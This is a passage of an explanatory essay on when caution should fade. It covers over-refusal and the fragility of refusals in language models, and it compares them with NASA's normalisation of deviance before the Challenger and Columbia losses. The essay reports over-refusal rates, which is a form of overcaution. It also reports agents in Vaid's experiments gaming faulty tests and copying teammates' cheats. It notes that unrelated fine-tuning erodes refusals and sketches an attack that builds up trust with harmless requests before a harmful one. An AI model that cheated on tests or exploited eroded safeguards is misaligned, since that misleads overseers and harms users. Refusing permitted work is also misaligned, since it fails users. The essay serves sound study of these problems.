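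When a lesson bans an action, the agent usually has to take that action to get the missing evidence. Doing so did little harm in the gem game, where a failed fusion used up some ingredients. The coding agent could run the cleanup command on a disposable copy of the files, record which version it tested and limit the new lesson to that version. If the command left the copy intact, the agent would have a reason to relax the warning, regardless of how long ago the accident happened or how often it had obeyed the note since.

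## Refusals in language models: too broad, yet easily eroded

A language model's refusal to help write a threatening letter usually comes from its weights, unlike the coding agent's written warning about the cleanup command. Caution held in the weights spreads to harmless requests, and later training unrelated to safety can weaken it.

### How refusals spread

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. This doesn't reliably teach it to refuse harmful requests, so developers add safety training afterwards. The simplest kind fine-tunes the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, mixed with ordinary requests paired with helpful answers. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, used 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals. Two of their three models then responded safely to more than 90% of harmful requests, but the refusal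 rate for harmless requests that looked harmful rose above 20%. One such request is "How to kill a python process", which is about stopping a computer program.

Refusals spread because training on one request changes weights that other requests also use. Lu and colleagues describe the effect roughly as follows:

change in the chance of refusing request B ∝ K(A, B)

A is a harmful request that the model is learning to refuse, and K measures how similarly training on A and on another request would change the model's weights. K was high between harmful and harmless-looking requests throughout safety training. In the smallest model, the chance of refusing ordinary requests, such as a request to describe how a hurricane forms, rose to about 10%.

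A tiny network like the one that learned about blue and yellow squares has the same problem. Suppose it has one weight for each word and learns to refuse "kill neighbour". The weights for "kill" and "neighbour" each rise to 0.5, so they add up to 1. "Kill process" then scores 0.5, although the network was never trained on it.

Harmless phrases pick up this association too. A request for help with a fake testimonial video also contains "create a video" and "can you help me", and the refusal attaches to those phrases. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) took harmful training requests and removed only the harmful part. "Break into a filing cabinet and steal documents" became a request to open one legally and retrieve documents. They then paraphrased the harmless versions more and more loosely and tested them on an "uncensored" version of Llama 3, which refused very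 little before safety training. The table gives the percentage of requests it refused.

| Harmless request | Before safety training | Trained on refusals only | Refusals given 20% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording, harm removed | 3.6 | 100.0 | 71.4 |
| Close paraphrase | 3.2 | 100.0 | 70.6 |
| Looser paraphrase | 3.2 | 99.6 | 64.3 |
| Loosest paraphrase | 2.0 | 96.4 | 45.4 |

The last column looks much like generalised fear, which is usually strongest for things that closely resemble the original cue. The middle column is less informative because a model trained only on refusals was given no examples of answering, like a person who has been bitten by every dog they have met.

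A single word can lead a model to refuse a harmless request. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, took harmless requests that eight models tended to refuse and replaced one word in each with a synonym that had no harmful associations. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing a word they had identified as unimportant changed refusals by at most 2 points.

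Zhang and colleagues also examined each model's internal activity just before it began its answer. They appended either a harmful word, such as "bomb", or a neutral one, such as "garden", to the same request and measured the difference in activity. For 21 of 24 word pairs, the harmful word shifted the activity in nearly the same direction. They used this shift to rank 71,583 words for one small model, Qwen3.5-4B. Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crimes ranked highest. When they added the ten highest-ranked words to harmless requests that the model almost never refused, refusals were 37 points higher than with neutral words.

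They call this reaction "fear", but the word is only a label for a change in refusals. The model may have had a reason to refuse, because in 98.6% of its refusals it treated the added word as part of the request. The synonym experiment is better evidence of oversensitivity, since the meaning stayed the same. The rankings also differed between models, with correlations of 0.36 to 0.76 between Qwen3.5-4B and the others, so a list of problem words for one model would not reliably apply to another.

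In a typical safety training example, the answer starts with a refusal statement, such as "I can't help with that", and then gives the reason. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that the statement itself is a significant cause of false refusals. This is plausibly because the same few words follow thousands of different requests, so the model can learn to produce them from a superficial cue without identifying what is wrong with the request.

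### Measuring over-refusal

In 2023, Röttger and colleagues introduced XSTest, which includes 250 handwritten requests that look harmful but are not. OR-Bench, introduced by Cui and colleagues in 2024, has about 80,000 such requests, including a harder subset of 1,319. A language model generated them from harmful seed words. OR-Bench also includes harmful requests, because a model that answers everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

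Many researchers count an answer as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "Sorry, I cannot". This takes little compute, but it misses polite evasions and can misclassify a useful answer that begins with an apology. Other researchers have a second language model judge each answer.

Scores on these tests depend heavily on the safety training. After Xue and colleagues trained the uncensored Llama 3 on refusals and about 22,000 ordinary examples, it refused 99.85% of the hard OR-Bench requests and 95.75% of a set of school maths problems. This was a small model with a crude form of safety training, so the figures illustrate the mechanism but are weak evidence about commercial products.

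Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives much lower rates for the company's own models. Anthropic tested them on harmless and harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. It ran each test twice, once on the bare model and once with the instructions the model receives on claude.ai, its consumer service.

| Model | Harmless requests refused: bare model | On claude.ai | Harmful requests handled safely: bare model | On claude.ai |
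|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 96.67% | 99.20% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 96.94% | 99.54% |

These rates are not comparable with OR-Bench scores, because Anthropic chose the requests and OR-Bench's hard subset collects ones that models tend to refuse. The rates also exclude blocks by classifiers, which are separate programs that can stop a request regardless of how the model would have answered. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5.1's classifiers still block some harmless uses, particularly in cybersecurity, and users would probably consider those blocks refusals.

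In all four models, the claude.ai instructions made both kinds of caution more common. Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests on sensitive subjects each day, 100 of them harmful. At Fable 5.1's rates, the model without the instructions would mishandle about five harmful requests a day and refuse no harmless ones. With the instructions, it would mishandle about one harmful request every two days and refuse about 34 harmless ones a day. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how serious the five mistakes would be. Some might be minor, because Anthropic grades strictly. In one case, the model declined to name a drug dose but explained how to make an injection safer, and answers like this could count against it.

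Models that act as agents face the same trade-off. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. By contrast, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, of the models compared, it helped most often with harmless security tasks and with dual-use ones, which could serve either defence or attack, but refused malicious ones least often. These tests, too, left out the safeguards Anthropic adds in production.

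### Teaching the difference

The main way to reduce over-refusal is to train models on harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones. The safe yellow square serves a similar purpose in fear experiments, because volunteers learn from it that the colour matters.

In the tiny network, this means adding "kill process" to the training as a request to answer. If the network trains on both requests until it gets both right, "kill" settles at 0.33, "neighbour" at 0.67 and "process" at −0.33. The score for a new harmless request such as "kill weeds" drops from 0.50 to 0.33, so the network is less likely to refuse it. But the score for "kill boss" drops by the same amount. Unless the network also learns what "boss" and "weeds" mean, any training that makes it more willing to answer one of these requests makes it more willing to answer both.

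This trade-off appeared when Xue and colleagues replaced the 22,000 ordinary examples with 248 harmless requests that matched the harmful training requests. Refusals on the hard OR-Bench requests fell from 99.85% to 59.21%, still far above the 16.83% before safety training, and refusals of maths problems fell from 95.75% to 0.99%. But on one set of harmful requests, the share that the model did not refuse rose from 1.36% to 7.95%.

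Lu and colleagues first trained the model to produce different patterns of internal activity for 500 harmful requests and 250 harmless-looking ones from XSTest. They then taught it to refuse through ordinary safety training. The table compares this method with safety training alone and with adding the XSTest requests to the safety training. It gives the percentage of OR-Bench requests that the model answered, followed by the percentage of harmful requests it handled safely.

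| Model | Safety training alone | With XSTest requests added | With the separation stage first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72 / 72 | 69 / 77 | 83 / 81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34 / 95 | 53 / 95 | 71 / 94 |
| Llama-3-8B | 59 / 93 | 59 / 91 | 85 / 91 |

The separation stage helped all three models. Safety on harmful requests fell by at most two points, and in the smallest model it improved. However, when another language model compared the two larger models' new answers with those from versions given safety training alone, it preferred the new ones only about 46% of the time. Scores on some knowledge tests also fell. Lu and colleagues did not test models close in size to the leading commercial ones, so it is unclear whether those would benefit as much.

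### How unrelated training weakens refusals

Over-refusal suggests that safety training is hard to limit to harmful requests, but the training is also easy to undo. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes work by Qi and colleagues (2023) and He and colleagues (2024), who found that fine-tuning on harmless examples can weaken a model's refusals, and that the choice of examples matters. A company that fine-tunes a model to summarise contracts could therefore make it less safe without meaning to.

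Lu and colleagues' formula offers one explanation, although they developed it for the opposite problem, in which a model that learns to refuse harmful requests also refuses harmless ones. The same overlap in the weights should make a model that learns to answer harmless requests also answer harmful ones. The tiny network lost part of what it had learned about the blue square in this way while it trained only on yellow ones.

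A second explanation is that the lesson is shallow. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Qi and colleagues showing that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer. A model writes each word based on the words before it, so once an answer begins with a refusal, the rest usually follows. Lu and colleagues draw on a later study, from 2025, that also found the first piece of text largely determines whether an answer is safe. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the shared reaction to harmful words was also strongest just before the answer began. If refusal depends on the first few words, a modest change to them could remove it.

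One repair is to train the model on answers that begin agreeably and then turn into a refusal, so that its caution does not depend entirely on how the answer opens. But this does not stop refusals from spreading to harmless requests. When Xue and colleagues trained Llama 2 this way, using only refusals, it refused 94.7% of the harmless versions of its harmful training requests and 61.9% of the loosest paraphrases.

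A third line of research concerns the amount of pretraining. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) proposed that models are "elastic" and tend to return to what they learned first. The argument treats a model as a compressed version of its training data. When further training disturbs the model, its compression of each dataset changes in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If the pretraining data were a thousand times larger than the safety data, the same disturbance would degrade what the model learned from the safety data about a thousand times more than what it learned in pretraining.

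According to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), this theory predicts that models should resist safety training at first, and that those with more of it should return to their earlier behaviour faster because they have moved further from where they began. In the original experiments, undoing safety training was consistently easier than adding it. Larger models lost the effects of that training faster at first and more slowly later. The 2024 researchers acknowledged that they had not tested elasticity throughout training, and that their theory depends on an assumption about how the data are distributed. The 2026 paper extends the theory from whole datasets to individual examples. If some examples pull the model back more than others, developers could leave those out and still teach it the new task.

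*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) attributes the loss of refusals after harmless fine-tuning to damage in a routing mechanism, the part of the model's processing that leads from a harmful request to a refusal. On this view, the model may still recognise that a request is harmful but no longer connect this to a refusal. This would explain why refusals are so fragile and why developers can recover them.

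### Displaced, not disproved

Extinction gives an animal evidence that the danger may have passed. Fine-tuning a model on contract summaries provides no such evidence, because the training includes no harmful requests and so never tests whether refusals are still necessary. The erosion of refusals is therefore a case of catastrophic forgetting, and an argument that caution should fade after a long safe period would not justify it.

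Contrast training is closer to extinction. The model sees a request it would refuse and learns from the example that it should answer. But it learns this from a developer's judgement rather than from what happened after the answer.

The comparison works better if refusal corresponds to the safety memory rather than to the fear. In Bouton's theory, the safety memory is learned second and is more fragile. A language model first learns to continue almost any text and then learns to refuse some requests, and the refusals are likewise easier to undo. Extra safety training also doesn't seem to keep a model from returning to its earlier behavior, just as longer extinction did not protect rats from renewal. But a model returns to that behavior only when someone trains it further.

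Wong found that extinction with a merely similar cue does little to reduce fear of the original. In language models, by contrast, training on harmless requests can weaken refusals of harmful ones, even when the requests have little in common.

The routing explanation raises the same question as extinction: does the original learning survive? Fast recovery would suggest savings but isn't enough to show them, because models learn refusals quickly anyway. Lu and colleagues cite a finding that a training set with about 5% refusals can produce safe responses to about 95% of harmful requests. A fair test would take one model that had been trained to refuse and one that hadn't, put both through the same harmless fine-tuning, and, once the first had lost its refusals, give both the same brief safety training. If the first then learned to refuse much faster, some of its original safety training must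 have survived.

### Emotion representations

Since a model's refusals can resemble fear from the outside, researchers have also looked for something like emotion inside it. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) summarises experiments in which Sofroniew and colleagues found patterns of internal activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotion concepts and appear across many contexts. Related emotions have similar patterns, which vary mainly along two dimensions, roughly how pleasant and how intense an emotion is. The model represents the current speaker's emotion separately from the other speaker's.

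When the researchers artificially strengthened or weakened these patterns, the model's preferences changed, and so did how often it misbehaved. This is stronger evidence than a correlation that the patterns affect the model's behavior, but it concerns concepts of emotion and does not establish that the model feels anything. The pattern for the present speaker also overlaps with the one for characters in third-person stories, so the model may use much the same mechanisms to represent its own part in a conversation as to follow a character in a novel.

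None of these findings shows an emotional state that lasts from one conversation to the next. The model computes these patterns from the text in its context. A threatening message that produces a fear-like pattern today will probably produce it again tomorrow because the weights are the same, not because the model remembers the threat. An agent with a written memory could carry a description of the threat into a later task, and reading it might produce a similar pattern.

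## Should caution fade when nothing goes wrong? The Space Shuttle case

Some of the artificial systems described above let caution fade with time. A developer might go further and count every uneventful day as evidence that the danger has passed. NASA's managers reasoned in much the same way about the Space Shuttle. Twice they got used to a fault that the design was supposed to rule out, and each time the fault destroyed a Shuttle and killed its seven astronauts.

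### Burned seals

The Shuttle took off using two solid-fuel boosters, each a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, and the engineers expected no hot gas to touch them. On 28 January 1986, the seals in one of Challenger's booster joints failed. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the problem to 1977, when the joint opened slightly in a pressure test, although the contractor, Morton Thiokol, had calculated that it would close. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, wrote that making no change would be "unacceptable". NASA later approved larger O-rings and thicker shims but kept the basic design.

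Hot gas first burned an O-ring on the second Shuttle flight, in 1981. After gas burned two more on a flight in February 1984, Thiokol argued that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber, and that a ring missing 0.095 inches had still sealed in the laboratory. NASA accepted the damage as a known risk and kept flying. On a flight in April 1985, gas burned a ring to a depth of 0.171 inches. That ring had never sealed, and the gas had begun to burn the backup ring too.

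Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, responded with a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying. Under Marshall's rules, a constraint stayed in force until engineers had fixed the cause or could show that the problem would not occur on the next flight. They had done neither, but Mulloy had the authority to waive the constraint and did so for six flights in a row. In December, Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems that had long been open. When the Commission asked Thiokol's Brian Russell why he had recommended closing this one while his team was still working on it, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before Challenger's launch, staff recorded the problem as closed. Mulloy later called this entry a mistake, but it kept the constraint from coming up at the final review.

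The forecast for Challenger's launch was unusually cold, and its joints were at about 31°F when it lifted off. Thiokol's engineers had advised waiting. The night before the launch, managers looked at the temperatures of earlier flights with damaged O-rings and saw no pattern, because the damage had occurred at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F. They had left out the flights without damage. The Commission included them and found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four cold ones would be only about 1 in 300.

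Those counts apply to the joints between segments. O-rings near the nozzle also burned on many warm flights, so cold was not the only cause. The leak check meant to make sure the rings would seal also contributed, because its air pressure blew holes in the putty that shielded them. As NASA raised the pressure in the nozzle joint from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 88%. But the check doesn't account for the effect of cold. In the Commission's list, 15 flights had the high-pressure check on the segment joints, and those joints were damaged on all four of the cold flights and two of the 11 warm ones. The uneventful flights provided useful evidence, but only to someone who compared their conditions with those of the damaged flights.

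### Falling foam

Insulating foam covered the Shuttle's external fuel tank. NASA's design rules prohibited the tank from shedding debris, because parts of the heat shield were so fragile that a thumbnail could mark them. After debris damaged the heat shield on the first flight, in 1981, engineers had to replace more than 300 tiles. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that foam came off on most flights. On 7 of the 72 flights with usable pictures, a piece came off the foam ramp on the left side of the strut joining the tank to the Shuttle.

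Managers gradually came to treat the strikes as a repair job between flights rather than a danger. In 1988, debris knocked a tile off the Shuttle Atlantis. A thick aluminium plate happened to lie underneath and may have been all that stopped the heat of re-entry from burning through. In October 2002, a large piece of the ramp hit a booster. Managers had formally classed every earlier ramp loss they knew of as an anomaly, which they had to resolve before the next launch. They did not class this one that way, and they let the deadline for finding its cause slip until after the next two flights. The second was Columbia's last flight, on which foam from the ramp broke open the left wing.

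According to one slide at the review where managers decided to keep flying, lost foam had not caused serious damage in 112 flights. NASA's safety office also estimated a 99% chance that the ramp area would not shed foam on a given flight. In its calculation, the office left out three earlier losses, included the right-hand ramp, which had never shed any foam, and did not account for how many flights had no pictures. The Board put the chance of foam loss at about 10%, ten times the safety office's figure.

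### Normalised deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the Challenger decision and called what happened "the normalization of deviance". *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* summarises her account, in which people under pressure to be efficient and follow the hierarchy gradually redefine something abnormal as normal. This can happen without anyone breaking a rule or knowingly risking lives. Engineers find something that the design did not allow for and conclude that the machine can tolerate it. That decision becomes a precedent, so they treat the next occurrence as expected behaviour. When a worse case does no harm, they extend the range of what they expect.

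The Board adopted this explanation for both accidents, but its support is weaker evidence than it seems because Vaughan largely wrote the chapter that does so. The chapter also says that NASA downgraded the booster joint's official danger rating before the Challenger accident. The Commission's documents show that NASA had in fact moved the joint into the most serious category in 1982, but some people went on using the old rating and treating the second O-ring as a reliable backup.

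The Commission placed more responsibility on individuals. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, the Commission concluded that managers there and at Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were dangerous and failed to tell senior officials. Not everyone had come to see the damage as normal. In July 1985, Thiokol's Roger Boisjoly warned in a memo that a failure could cost lives, and in October his colleague Robert Ebeling opened a report with the word "HELP!" Vaughan's account fits the foam better, because the Board found no similar record of growing alarm.

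In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman compared the launches to Russian roulette. The Board objected that a roulette player knows the next shot may be fatal, while NASA's staff thought each flight was safe. The two views are compatible, since Feynman's point about the odds holds whatever NASA's staff believed.

Another problem with Vaughan's theory is that it starts from cases that ended in disaster. Engineers on a complicated machine accept many anomalies, and most never hurt anyone. Without knowing how often accepted anomalies prove harmless, we can't tell how reliably a growing tolerance for faults predicts an accident.

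### What a run of safe flights can show

Before Challenger, the Shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. If every flight has the same risk p, the chance of n safe flights in a row is:

chance of n safe flights = (1 − p)^n

If each flight had a 12% chance of disaster, the chance of 24 flights in a row without one would be about 5%. The record therefore could not rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, a disaster rate of almost one flight in eight.

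Feynman found that NASA's working engineers put the risk of losing a shuttle on a given flight at roughly 1 in 100, while its managers put it at 1 in 100,000. The chance of 24 safe flights is 79% under the engineers' estimate and almost 100% under the managers'. After those flights, someone who had thought the two estimates equally likely should therefore have raised the probability of the managers' figure only from 50% to 56%. The loss of Challenger was much more informative, because the full record of 24 safe flights and one loss is nearly 800 times as likely under the engineers' estimate.

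| Safe trials in a row | Highest risk not ruled out (95% level) | Chance of this run if the risk is 1 in 100 | Chance if it is 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 12% | 79% | 99.98% |
| 87 | 3.4% | 42% | 99.9% |
| 299 | 1% | 5% | 99.7% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | almost 0 | 5% |

The second row covers the missions between the two accidents. A Shuttle with a 1 in 100 risk of loss per flight had a 42% chance of completing them all safely, so seventeen years without a loss was weaker evidence of safety than it felt. NASA would have needed about 300,000 safe flights, or one a day for more than 800 years, to support the managers' figure.

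These calculations assume that every flight faces the same conditions. Challenger's joints were 22 degrees colder than those on any previous flight, so the earlier record was even less relevant than the table suggests.

Near misses can reveal a risk much sooner than losses. Feynman pointed out that if failure is reasonably likely, trouble should show up well before a disaster, as it did with the O-rings. NASA's officials found the same damage reassuring. On one flight, an O-ring burned to a third of the depth that would make it fail, and they called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a new bridge on which a beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The bridge would not have a safety factor of three, because the beam was not supposed to crack at all.

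The same calculation applies to the coding agent that once wiped a customer's files. Suppose it runs the cleanup command 299 times without asking and nothing goes wrong. The risk of an accident could still be 1% per run, which would mean about ten accidents a day if copies of the agent run the command 1,000 times a day. If the agent did ask each time, a hundred weeks without an accident would be even weaker evidence of safety, since the people it asked may have caught its mistakes.

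With software, unlike the Shuttle, it may be feasible to run 300,000 trials on disposable copies. But the copies would have to include the unusual conditions that make the command dangerous. NASA would have learned little about a launch at 31°F from a thousand more launches in warm weather.

### Reasons to let caution fade

Still, caution shouldn't always be permanent. A model that refuses harmless requests fails its users, and an agent that never retries an action can't learn that the action has become safe. Attention is also limited. NASA expected many anomalies on every mission, and if it had grounded the fleet for each one, the Shuttle would hardly have flown.

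Caution can also fade for good reasons. By Feynman's count, the Shuttle's main engines failed seriously about 16 times in some 250,000 seconds of running, but 13 of those failures came in the first half. Engineers had studied the failures on special test rigs and apparently fixed many of the causes, so they had grounds for more confidence. Even then, Feynman thought it reasonable to expect at least one surprise in the next 250,000 seconds.

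The same engines also provide a bad example. NASA's original rule allowed a part to run for only half as long as two test samples had run without failing. When cracks appeared in turbine blades, NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds, a running time at which inspectors had already found a crack. Some officials then argued that a cracked blade had not failed unless it broke. These changes let the engines pass without making them safer.

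A rule that nobody can follow may also teach people to ignore rules. The first Shuttle flight broke the ban on debris, and NASA kept both the ban and the foam. In 1983, less than a week before a launch that would have violated a requirement for backup systems, NASA waived the requirement. Two managers told the Commission that NASA did this so the Shuttle could fly, but the official who signed the waiver denied it. An AI system with too many rigid rules seems likely to invite similar workarounds. Users might rephrase their requests until one got through, or switch to a model with fewer safeguards.

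### Reasons to keep it

The strongest objection in the table is that safe trials provide very little evidence about rare, severe harm. Deliberate deception makes them even less informative, because a person, unlike an O-ring, can behave well to gain trust. If a model becomes less cautious after 50 harmless requests, an attacker can send 50 harmless requests and then the harmful one. This is an inference from how such a rule would work, not an experimental finding, but it suggests that a user's clean record should not give them access to anything seriously dangerous.

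Restraint can also disappear because of what others do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 AI agents based on six leading models. The agents had to solve programming problems that each included a faulty test, which every correct answer failed. Their instructions prohibited writing code just to pass a test and told them to stop and report any problem they could not solve properly. Making the faulty test pass anyway counted as cheating.

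When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's work, 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when an added line explained that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Rejecting the cheat from the start did not stop all the copying either. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated too.

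This looks like rapid normalisation of deviance, since the agents saw someone break a rule and get away with it. But they may have learned how to pass the test more than they learned that breaking the rule was acceptable. Every honest solution failed the faulty test, and the teammate's code showed them how to pass. That would explain why so many agents copied work marked as rejected.

The habit carried over to new problems, at least within the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. The models' weights never changed, so most of the effect seems to depend on the conversation. Lasting damage would require the example to enter a shared memory or later training, which Vaid did not test.

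Vaid also planted one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see six neighbours' work. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings helped if they came early. In one experiment, after a warning from an honest agent, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, but 82% did when it was already recorded as accepted.

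The results differ greatly between models. Most of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The researchers planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes how strongly cheating spreads outside the laboratory as unclear, because agents that find others' cheating may already have been looking for a way to cheat.

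### Conditions for relaxing caution

One solution is to fix some limits permanently and leave the rest to judgement. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, combines the two. OpenAI writes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) that it wants models to use good judgement where their instructions run out, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct the model within them, and users direct it within the developers' constraints. OpenAI does not propose this for learned caution, but the same approach could make a warning about severe harm a fixed limit that never fades, and let a warning about wasted time change with experience.

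Deciding which warnings belong on which side is hard. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases. Models may also violate limits they have learned. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the new Spec (凤凰网, *OpenAI重构AI模型指南*, 2026). Vaid's agents cheated even though their instructions prohibited it, and NASA flew the Shuttle for years in breach of its own debris rule. For the most serious harms, it would be safer for separate software to block the action, whatever the model outputs.

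Marshall's rule for lifting a launch constraint is a better model than a timer for warnings that can fade. The rule required a fix or a good reason to believe that the problem would not recur. Under the same rule, the coding agent's warning would stay, no matter how many weeks passed without an incident, until an engineer had repaired the cleanup command or shown that it could no longer reach customers' files.

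Such a rule can also fail, as it did at NASA. Mulloy told the Commission that he took the constraint to mean checking whether new damage was within past experience, which let earlier damage justify more of the same. A fix can also rest on a wrong theory. After foam came off the ramp in 1990, engineers drilled small holes to release trapped gas, but the ramp shed foam again two years later. It would be sensible to also require that the near misses stop, because if they continue after the repair, nobody has found the whole cause.

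Human approval is another common safeguard. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026) reports that the new Model Spec adds a principle of cooperating when people monitor, correct or shut down a model. People approved every Shuttle launch, but the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that those who made the final decision on Challenger did not know the recent history of the O-rings or that Thiokol had first advised against launching below 53°F. Nobody had invited a safety representative to the discussion the night before the launch. A year earlier, an 18-page analysis of O-ring damage had shrunk to one page by the time it reached the top-level review, and that page did not mention temperature.

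Mulloy could waive the constraint he had imposed, and he was also responsible for having the boosters ready to fly. An agent that can delete its own warnings is in a similar position. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board proposed that an independent engineering authority, with no responsibility for schedules or costs, should have the power to grant waivers. The equivalent for an AI system would be an approver who sees the original incident as well as a summary, and who gains nothing from approving quickly.

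Finally, a system can stop using a warning without deleting it. Some of the agent memories described earlier do this by archiving every observation or checking changes before storing them. Vaid's results support a related precaution for shared memories, keeping bad examples where agents won't read them, because agents still copy examples marked as rejected.

An archived warning is useful only if something brings it back. The record of the burned O-rings still existed, but once staff had marked the problem as closed, the system stopped raising it before launches. A safer design would store the conditions under which people had judged the action safe and restore the warning whenever a new case fell outside them. For the boosters, a forecast below 53°F would have restored it. Waiting for an accident to restore the warning is acceptable only when the harm is small or reversible, for the same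 reason that the delivery robot should not retry a potentially fatal shortcut just because time has passed.
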